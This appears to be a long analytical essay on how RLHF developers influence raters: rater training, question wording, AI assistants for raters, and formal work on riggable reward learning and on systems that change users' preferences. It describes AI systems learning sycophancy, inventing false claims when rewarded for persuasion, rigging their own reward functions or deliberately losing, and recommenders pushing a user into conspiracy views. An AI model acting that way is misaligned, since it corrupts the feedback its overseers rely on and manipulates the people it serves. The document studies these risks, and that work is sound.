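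Some evidence suggests that people kept their own views after the training. The researchers asked them how often they had agreed that the path with the higher taught score was better, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group only 4.2. The partial-return group had often disagreed with the rule they followed, so the training evidently changed their answers more than their opinions. This supports the researchers' claim, but it also means the group's answers were a poor guide to which path they thought was better.

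A developer working on a real system has no official list of rewards to check against. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why watching people more closely won't supply one. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes:

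behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only the left-hand side, which is people's answers. In the van example, if 88% of people take the direct path, they may value coins at +1 and choose by regret, or they may value coins at −1 and choose by partial return. In the second case, the coin path scores −4 and the direct path scores −2, so the prediction is the same 88%. After an intervention changes people's answers, a developer who sees only those answers could therefore attribute the change to either the planner or the wants.

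More comparisons would separate these two explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that others always remain. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the person's planner might produce that behaviour regardless of what the person wants. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because the theory that someone wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want, and is consistently bad at getting it, is about as simple as the sensible theory.

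People still manage to work out what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an ordinary mistake. A developer can rely on the same assumptions. But the developer is then also assuming that an intervention changed only how people expressed their preferences, and can't confirm this from the answers collected under that intervention.

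A developer could look for other evidence, for example by asking raters the ordinary question again some weeks after the training. If their old answers return, what they want probably did not change. If the old answers don't return, the raters may have changed their minds or may just have formed a habit.

Asking raters to explain their choices does not reliably reveal their judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, and sometimes swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Some people missed the swap and justified the response they had rejected. Others also missed it but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a judgment can persist even when the rater misreports it. Raters who form a preference only when asked may have had no earlier preference for the training to leave unchanged.

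### Judging the displayed number

Participants could see the number on the screen but not why it was there. During practice, everyone in this experiment had seen both the score and the opportunity cost. The rating screen then showed at most one of them, and an attentive person could have noticed this and wondered why. Because of an error, these participants also never saw the consent form. The researchers reported the error to their ethics board.

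Nobody told people to use the number, so they could ignore it without disobeying anyone. The influence therefore does better on the test of whether people can resist it, but worse on the test of whether they can recognise it, because a number shown beside each option without explanation looks like neutral information or a hint about the right answer. A short note saying what the number leaves out, and that using it is optional, would have made the display more transparent without making it harder to resist.

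The result of the reasons test depends on which number people saw. The question was which path showed better behaviour, and everyone knew the aim was to maximise profit. Opportunity cost measures exactly how much profit was lost by taking a path. The score is also accurate and relevant, but it leaves out everything that happens after the path ends. In the earlier example, people would see 0 beside the van that is wandering off and −2 beside the one that has nearly reached its destination. Noggle's standard that attention should go to what matters most counts against showing only the score, even though it is accurate.

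### Judging the training

The training was much more open about how people were supposed to answer. They knew which rule to follow and got feedback when they broke it. But as the researchers describe it, the training covered how to apply the rule and not the reason for it, which was to suit an algorithm.

It was also harder to resist. Someone who has just seen an answer marked wrong is unlikely to give the same kind of answer again, particularly in a paid study. The low agreement in the partial-return group suggests that people followed the rule without being convinced by it. A developer who later regretted the training could not tell from the data how these people would have answered without it.

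The final question was "which path has the highest score so far?", so only the score mattered, and the training taught people how to find it. The training therefore does well on the reasons test. But people were now doing arithmetic instead of reporting a preference, so a developer who stored the results as "human preferences" would be misdescribing them.

The best defence of such training is that it teaches people how to add up what they care about but leaves them free to decide what that is. For example, a developer might tell raters of tutoring sessions to judge only the help already given. A rater who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about patience could both still express that in their ratings. But the choice between judging what has happened so far and judging where things are heading also involves values. A rater who thinks the whole point of tutoring is what the student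 can do afterwards could not express that under this rule.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, raters who provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and raters who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Practice with marked answers suits raters who extend the designers' judgment, and it can suit raters who provide evidence about facts if it makes them better at finding those facts. But Coyne argues that calibrating raters through worked examples, and overriding them when they deviate, suppresses the independence they need to have any authority. The same training would spoil a survey of what the public prefers.

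Developers could avoid some of this influence by changing the algorithm. Uninfluenced people choose more by regret than by partial return, so they would need less training to match an algorithm that assumes regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that no model will fit everyone, and that partial return is simpler to use. Convenience for the developer is a fairly weak reason to train people in a rule they agree with only about half the time. The case for training people in regret is stronger, because it required a smaller change and the people trained in it mostly agreed with the rule.

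### Judging the reworded question

Raters could read every word of the question, but they did not know that the researchers had chosen its wording for the direction in which it was likely to push them. The researchers had to ask something, but that does not justify the direction they chose, as the earlier discussion of the inevitability argument showed. They chose the control group's question to reduce influence, but even that group had seen a running score while practising.

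The surgeon's choice between survival and death rates was manipulative because both wordings gave the same information. The questions "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" are about different things. In the van example, the coin path has better immediate outcomes and the direct path reflects a better decision, so one person could give both answers without inconsistency. A rater who answers either question honestly is responding to a relevant reason and is not being pressured.

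The risk arises after the rater has finished. If the developer keeps the choice but discards the question's wording, it treats a judgment about immediate outcomes as a general preference. The rater cannot prevent this, and outsiders usually cannot detect it. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) compares RLHF to survey research and finds that it falls short of that field's standards, including on whether the questions measure what developers take them to measure. It also concludes that developers disclose too little about how they select and instruct raters for outsiders to evaluate the values that end up in a system.

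Recording which question each answer responds to would remove much of the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately collect one set of answers about outcomes and another about decisions, and design the algorithm to learn from both. Their example is a lottery. People asked about outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, and people asked about decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. The two answers would contradict each other if an algorithm treated them as the same kind of preference, but an algorithm that kept track of the questions could learn that money is good and that lottery tickets are a bad way to get it.

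## AI help for the people who rate AI

The researchers set the rewards in the delivery game themselves, so the numbers on its screen were correct. Raters of real systems sometimes get help from another AI system, and often nobody has checked whether that help is right. The help's influence on raters is partly designed and partly learned, because the developer decides what kind of help they see but a trained system supplies the content.

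Developers use AI help because many outputs are too long or technical for people to judge unaided. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reports that OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every change to its internal code and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. Outsiders know less about AI help for the raters whose judgments train models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using research methods for AI-assisted oversight in production.

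The AI usually gives raters a written critique listing an output's faults, a suggested verdict (often with a confidence score), or evidence, such as quotations from web pages, that they use to reach their own verdict.

### Critiques that find faults and invent them

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list the flaws in short summaries. People who saw up to eight critiques written by a model listed about 50% more flaws than people who saw none. Some of the summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which people found 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms was about the same in both groups (71% with the critiques and 73% without).

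The critiques also lowered the average score for model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters who notice more flaws should give lower scores, but this assistant only pointed out faults, and it produced critiques even for good summaries. If a critic is better at finding faults in one kind of output than another, raters will give that kind lower scores.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code. It caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, and together they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone.

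CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted problems that CriticGPT had made up.

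### Ten groups of fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared several kinds of help for people recruited online to judge whether a chatbot's sentences were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority answer counted as correct.

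The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But it was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while a majority vote of people was right about 71.3% of them. Using people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest was right 89.3% of the time, better than either alone.

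Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unreliable on. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection or arrangement of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five of these groups on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
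|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

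Selected quotations, shown with the search results, were the only kind of help that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but raters did worse than chance when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as raters doing worse with AI help than without it on items the AI gets wrong. They found it in the groups that saw the AI's verdict with evidence and reasoning, with or without a confidence score, and in the group that saw the verdict with only a confidence score. Seeing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy. A wrong verdict may therefore mislead raters more when an argument or confidence score seems to support it.

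Raters over-relied on the AI even though every assisted group had read several times that it could be wrong. Some raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but they over-relied on the AI just as much.

The advantage of showing raters quotations is uncertain. The group that saw them did not do significantly better than most of the other assisted groups. The researchers later collected more answers from people who saw quotations, and combining these with the AI's verdicts raised accuracy to 91.3%, but this round was open to people who had already practised the task. In a later comparison among more experienced raters, the combined method reached 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, so practice probably explains much of the earlier gain. For these raters, seeing all the assistance, including the confidence score, reduced accuracy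 on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

### Whether raters catch the AI's mistakes

Two follow-up studies tried giving raters more than one answer to consider. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which an AI model had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching mistakes.

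*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern. In the study, 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including whether a chatbot was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short rationale for each. Others worked through a series of smaller questions, many of which the AI had already answered. The table gives the accuracy of majority votes, usually among three people.

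| Kind of help | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 89.7% → 81.2% |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Assisted raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, even though overall accuracy was similar with and without help. Correcting those mistakes is a large part of the reason for asking people. The study did not separate the effect of assistance from other differences between the groups. The assistants also had no web search, which may have made raters less accurate on factual questions.

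Shi and colleagues had hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters notice when the AI's top answer was wrong. But when another answer on the list was correct, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on a set of items about lying and 16% on a set about emotional understanding. Choosing at random from three answers would have done better, so the wrong answers must have been persuasive.

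People don't always over-rely on AI help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court documents with an AI tool caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Checking a document against a list of requirements may be easier than telling whether a chatbot is lying.

When a question has no single right answer, an AI assistant can change people's answers without anyone being able to show that the new ones are wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people label the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked alone and by 81 to 87% when they saw its suggestions, even if the screen said they came from AI. People found the theme "basing decisions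 on data" in 4 quotations without suggestions and in 19 with them. Those who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its own labels had not changed. A developer could easily mistake the higher score for evidence that the model understands people well.

### Evidence a rater can check

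These results help to sharpen the reasons test, the test of whether an influence works by showing people relevant considerations. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only "yes" must trust the answer or solve the maze, but someone who sees a highlighted path can check it in seconds. In the earlier studies that Fok and Weld review, the only explanations that clearly helped people and AI do better together than either did alone were ones people could use to check the answer.

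An AI's verdict can still be a reason to believe something if, for example, the AI is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. But a rater who merely repeats the verdict adds no information, and a developer who records that rating as an independent human judgment counts the AI's opinion twice. On DeepMind's 280 difficult sentences, the AI's verdict was a poor guide because unassisted raters were right more often than the AI.

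Some answers are also easier to check than others. A programmer can run code to confirm a bug that a critic has reported, but cannot easily confirm that the critic has found every bug. A rater who relies on a critic's report of no faults is therefore trusting a claim that is hard to check.

Evidence helps only if people examine it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which people treated fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Genuine quotations can also mislead if the assistant leaves out others that support the opposite conclusion. Jain and colleagues used software to confirm that each quotation matched its source, and also showed raters the search results the AI had chosen from. Raters who took the time could therefore look for what it had left out.

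The DeepMind study did well on transparency, because raters saw the help in a box labelled as coming from an AI and possibly misleading. It did less well at letting them resist the influence, since neither warnings nor money stopped them from following bad advice. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgment before showing them any advice. This would also make the influence easier to reverse, because the developer could measure how far the assistant had moved people's answers and return to the first ones if the advice proved unreliable. But it would take longer, and some raters might stick to a wrong first answer to be consistent.

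### Training an assistant on agreement

Developers have to train the assistant too, and they may use the judgments of the people it is supposed to help. CriticGPT, for example, learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques. McAleese and colleagues recognised that contractors might be swayed by style or unable to tell whether an obscure criticism was correct, so they had contractors plant bugs in the code before rating critiques of it. Each contractor then knew of at least one real fault to look for. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

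Raters' tastes also influenced what people saw in the DeepMind study. Several runs of the fact-checker usually reached the same verdict, and the researchers displayed the output that a reward model scored highest. That reward model had learned from the preferences of the people who wrote the fact-checker's training examples. The study doesn't show whether choosing outputs this way made the text more persuasive when it was wrong.

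If a developer rewarded the assistant whenever raters ended up agreeing with it, training would favour showing them its verdicts. In the DeepMind study, raters' answers matched the AI's verdict roughly 74% of the time when they saw its quotations, reasoning and verdicts, and 62% when they saw only search results and quotations, even though they were more accurate in the second case. (These figures are calculated from the table, counting every wrong answer as agreement where the AI was wrong.) The assistant could also learn a form of sycophancy, in which it guesses what a rater already thinks and supplies arguments for it, leaving the rater feeling well supported but making the same mistakes as before.

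Rewarding persuasion alone can also encourage an assistant to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained language models by rewarding them only for how far they changed a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, false claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Real people may react differently, but in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the changes that made chatbots more persuasive to human participants also tended to make them less accurate.

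If an assistant wrongly approves a kind of output, raters who trust it will score that output highly, and training will make it more common. Disagreement between raters and the assistant would normally alert the developer, but it becomes rarer as raters learn to defer. A developer can preserve some of that disagreement by having other people rate a sample of outputs without help. It can also reward the assistant for finding planted errors rather than for getting raters to agree with it. Both methods work only for errors that people can recognise or know how to plant, but raters most need help with the errors they cannot recognise.

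## Formal tests for systems that can influence what they learn

An assistant trained on raters' agreement can raise its score by changing the judgments it learns from. Several computer scientists have tried to work out mathematically which learning methods allow this. Developers could apply a mathematical test before training, without first having to settle what manipulation is or whether a machine can intend it.

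*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such a system can do well either by earning reward under its current reward function or by steering the learning towards one that is easier to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm earns reward when a user enters the right password. It nominally asks for the password, but it earns more reward by telling the user what the password is.

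### A child who asks one parent

Their main example is a child who is unsure whether to value becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if they come to value banking and 1 if they come to value medicine. The child wants as much reward as possible, measured by whichever reward function they end up with.

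Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect picked the career by picking the parent. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable.

A system with a riggable process may even give up points to get a more favorable answer. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child values. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 9 points and asking the father yields 1. But a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would each have been a point better off asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never involves a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that,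 for any riggable process, the reward functions that the answers stand for can be reassigned so that the best policy does involve such a loss.

Now suppose the child has no idea what either parent thinks, and all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can expect 5.5 from asking either one and has no motive to favour one. The process is therefore unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because the parents disagree in half of the cases, and in those cases the child's choice of parent decides the career.

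In the last version, the child knows that the parents agree but not what they agree on. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled and that the child cannot change, so the process is uninfluenceable.

### The two definitions

Unriggability is a condition on averages. Before the system acts, one can calculate the average reward function it will end up with:

average learned reward function = Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

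Here π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A history h is a complete sequence of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions the process might assign after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the sum is the same for every policy, from any point in the interaction onwards. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the sum is half banking and half medicine whichever parent the child asks. When the child knows that the parents disagree, the sum is all banking if the child asks one parent and all medicine if the child asks the other.

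Uninfluenceability is stricter. It requires that the system's beliefs about the right reward function come entirely from its beliefs about the world:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

R is a reward function and μ is a possible world, such as one where both parents say "banker". In each possible world, the right reward function is fixed, and the system's actions only help it find out which world it is in.

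The child who has no idea what the parents think fails this condition. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so the world's verdict must be banking. If the child asks the father instead, the verdict must be medicine by the same reasoning, but a world can have only one verdict.

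A chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin flip decides whether a system plays white or black, and the system normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the average reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. The system should still choose the swap and play to lose, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

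Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, which is that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process produces the same average rewards and the same best behaviour, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. They illustrate this with the child who has no idea what the parents think. If both parents say "banker", the right reward function is 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine, and if they disagree, it is 0.5 times banking plus 0.5 times medicine. A child who hears "banker" from the mother cannot tell whether the father agrees, and the average of the two reward functions is exactly banking.

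The construction is valid, but it is odd because two parents who both recommend banking have given no reason to think that medicine has negative value. The theorem also applies to the chess example, where the process is unriggable and so has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same best behaviour. A system using that counterpart would satisfy the stricter definition but would still swap its rewards and lose on purpose. A developer who proves that a process is uninfluenceable therefore also has to check that the verdict attached to each possible world is sensible.

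### The sealed envelope

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose having the system learn from something it cannot affect. They imagine telling a system to maximise the reward described in an envelope. If somebody wrote the description an hour ago, the system can only find out what it is, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the system can write its own instead. The developer can avoid this problem by telling it to maximise whatever somebody would have written if the system had never been switched on. The system could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing from its own message about what the person would have written.

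The researchers tested this idea on a small grid. A simulated robot starts between its father, one square to the west, and its mother, two squares to the east. Money to the north and a stethoscope to the south represent two careers. The robot loses 0.1 points with each move. The ordinary robot adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and until then treats the two careers as equally likely to be correct. The counterfactual robot pursues the career its mother would name if it went to her, which the researchers treat as the correct answer.

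| What the robot knows about the parents | What the ordinary robot does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
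| They agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling. The ordinary robot can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but the prediction doesn't count until a parent has spoken, so the robot avoids both parents and collects the money while it is still formally undecided. In the first row it makes the opposite mistake and goes to the mother for an answer it could already predict.

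The counterfactual robot avoids these errors only because the researchers decided that the mother's answer was the right one, so the designer chooses the parent instead of the system. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable. A developer who wants an uninfluenceable process therefore has to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Developers who expect to make mistakes may reasonably prefer to keep the ability to correct them.

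### Developers choose whom to ask

A developer who recruits raters is in the same position as the child. Suppose a company has two pools of raters and knows from earlier projects that one likes chatty answers and the other likes brief ones. If the company hires the first pool because chatty answers keep people on the app longer, and then announces that people prefer chatty answers, it has rigged its own learning process. The two parents could also be two wordings of one question, since a developer who knows which answer each wording favours can choose the result.

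As with the company policy presented as "human preferences", the company can treat every rater fairly and still mislead the public.

A developer who hires the cheaper pool of raters without knowing their preferences is like the child who doesn't know what the parents think. The choice still affects the finished system, though it isn't biased towards any particular result. That is a good reason to report who the raters were, even when nobody had a motive to pick them unfairly.

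Developers can reduce their influence over the result by fixing the wording and the population before they collect any answers, then drawing raters from that population at random. They then can't change the wording or the population after seeing the answers to get a result they prefer. But a company that already knows how a group will answer can still determine the result by choosing that group, so outsiders also need to know why the company chose it.

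The child's reason for asking one parent rather than the other matters, but the definitions cannot capture it. A child might ask the mother because she has worked in both professions and the father has worked in neither. If the child also knows what each parent will say, the process is riggable by definition because the result depends on whom the child asks, even though it is sensible to consult the better-informed parent.

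The definitions also cover only how a system arrives at its goal, not how it treats people afterwards. A system that follows a sealed instruction to sell more insurance could still lie to every customer.

### When the system can change the person

In the favourable version of the parent example, the parents' opinion stays the same while the child learns what it is. A chatbot that talks to someone every day may change that person's opinion. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning to include this possibility. It replaces the standard model's single reward function with one for each of the person's "cognitive states". A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can move the person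 from one state to another.

In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal once the system stops. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions differently:

| | Leave Bob alone | Expose Bob to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

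Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, so no policy is best for both.

Suppose a developer adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, step by step, which is roughly how recommendation systems trained on clicks work. Over n steps, the totals are:

leaving Bob alone: 10n

exposing Bob every time: −100 + 100(n − 1)

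Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and exposure scores 0. Over three steps, exposure scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Over ten, the scores are 800 and 100. Exposure does better in longer interactions because Bob's objection lowers the score only once, while his approval raises it at every later step.

To add the two Bobs' ratings together, a developer has to assume that 100 points means the same to both. A defender of this approach might say that if ordinary Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his rating should be far below −100, and the sum would then protect him. Carroll and colleagues answer that the other Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and each would keep giving more extreme ratings to outweigh the other.

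In another constructed case, the system influences a person even though both the person's original self and changed self prefer inaction. The original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and the changed self gives inaction 25 and influence 20, so both rate inaction 5 points higher. Over two steps, leaving the person alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. The system gains by creating the changed self because that self scores both actions higher.

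### How far ahead the system plans

Limiting the system to planning two steps ahead would protect Bob, because influencing him increases its reward only over three steps or more. But this limit wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead picks the headline without accounting for the lost trust. This problem was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

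A longer planning horizon brings back the slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, which makes it worthwhile for the system to build addictive habits in users. They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person can change only once, and permanently. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run than the system could ever get from the unchanged person, influencing the person is the best policy whenever the horizon is long enough.

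### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

A developer could also decide directly which version of the person should judge the system, instead of adjusting the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps explain where these methods go wrong. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he would hate being one.

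The table includes what a system would do if it met Bob in his ordinary state.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Exposed, over three steps or more | Rewards creating a self who is easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Exposed, even in a single step | Ignores every earlier self |
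| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in early views, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Cannot aim to improve on those selves, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how the person changes | Left alone | Rules out welcome changes too, and often leaves only inaction |
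| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Still favours clickbait, and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody selects as correct | Depends on the selection | Needs a moral judgment, and can still push people away from the selected self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | Left alone | One self's objection can block everything except inaction |

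ParetoUD combines "unambiguous desirability", the requirement in the table, with Pareto efficiency. If several policies satisfy every self, the system must not pick one when another would be better for some self and worse for none.

Initial reward can give a system a reason to change the person who set its goal, even though the system cannot alter the goal itself. It looks safest at first because a system judged only by Bob's original preferences gains nothing from giving him new ones. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, it will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. By serving Derek's original ambition, the system turns him into somebody who regrets that ambition, and it then keeps encouraging him to write.

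Carroll and colleagues compare the RLHF of language models to final reward, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. On this view, flattery and false confidence are rewarded for the same reason that converting Bob is. They acknowledge that such comparisons involve simplifications. Reading one answer hardly changes a rater, so the comparison explains the incentive better than it predicts how strongly a trained model will respond to it.

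Three of the objectives also need a definition of inaction. That is simple enough in Bob's case, but a news app has to put something at the top of the screen. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is lying on her couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. In this state, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is exercising, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't want it, so she now rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100.

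These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two situations have the same possible actions and the same pattern of change. Every objective in the table therefore gives the same result for tired Diana as for ordinary Bob. Five of them influence neither person, so Diana doesn't exercise. Real-time reward and final reward get Diana to exercise, but they also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Many people would welcome the trainer's influence and object to the other system's. Carroll and colleagues don't insist on this judgment, since nudging Diana against her wishes may be paternalistic. They argue only that if the right policy is to nudge her and leave Bob alone, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can recommend both, because the two cases have the same structure.

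One could object that the model is just incomplete, and that its numbers should include whatever makes conspiracy theories worse than exercise. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that developers could get all the morally relevant information from people's ratings. Their doubt seems justified. A developer could discount Bob's second self because deception produced him, but someone would first have to decide whether deception is a reason to discount him, and by how much, and the formula can't settle either question.

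The numbers don't show how the change happens. Suppose the trainer gets Diana off the couch by inventing an alarming result from her last blood test, while Bob changes his mind after reading accurate documents about a conspiracy that really took place. Many people would now reverse their verdicts, though every number could stay the same. Transparency and respect for reasoning depend on details like these, so a table of before-and-after ratings can't capture either. The model comes closer to representing reversibility, because reversibility includes whether a person can change back. But Bob recovers only when the system stops, and the model does not specify whether he could stop it himself.

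### Letting people's wishes about change decide

Perhaps the missing information should come from Bob and Diana themselves. They may have views about what kind of person they want to become, which the model includes only indirectly, through the ratings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that representing these views explicitly would help.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a person's wish not to have the racist instincts they have. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Someone may be happy for a friend to argue them into vegetarianism but not for a company to convert them with subliminal advertising. Franklin and colleagues use both concepts to distinguish permissible changes from manipulation,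 and argue that a good result does not always justify how a system achieved it.

This can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. When Diana is tired, she may reject today's nudge to exercise but still want to become someone who exercises. She may even have hired the trainer to ignore her excuses. In his ordinary state, Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, and he presumably never asked anyone to make him one.

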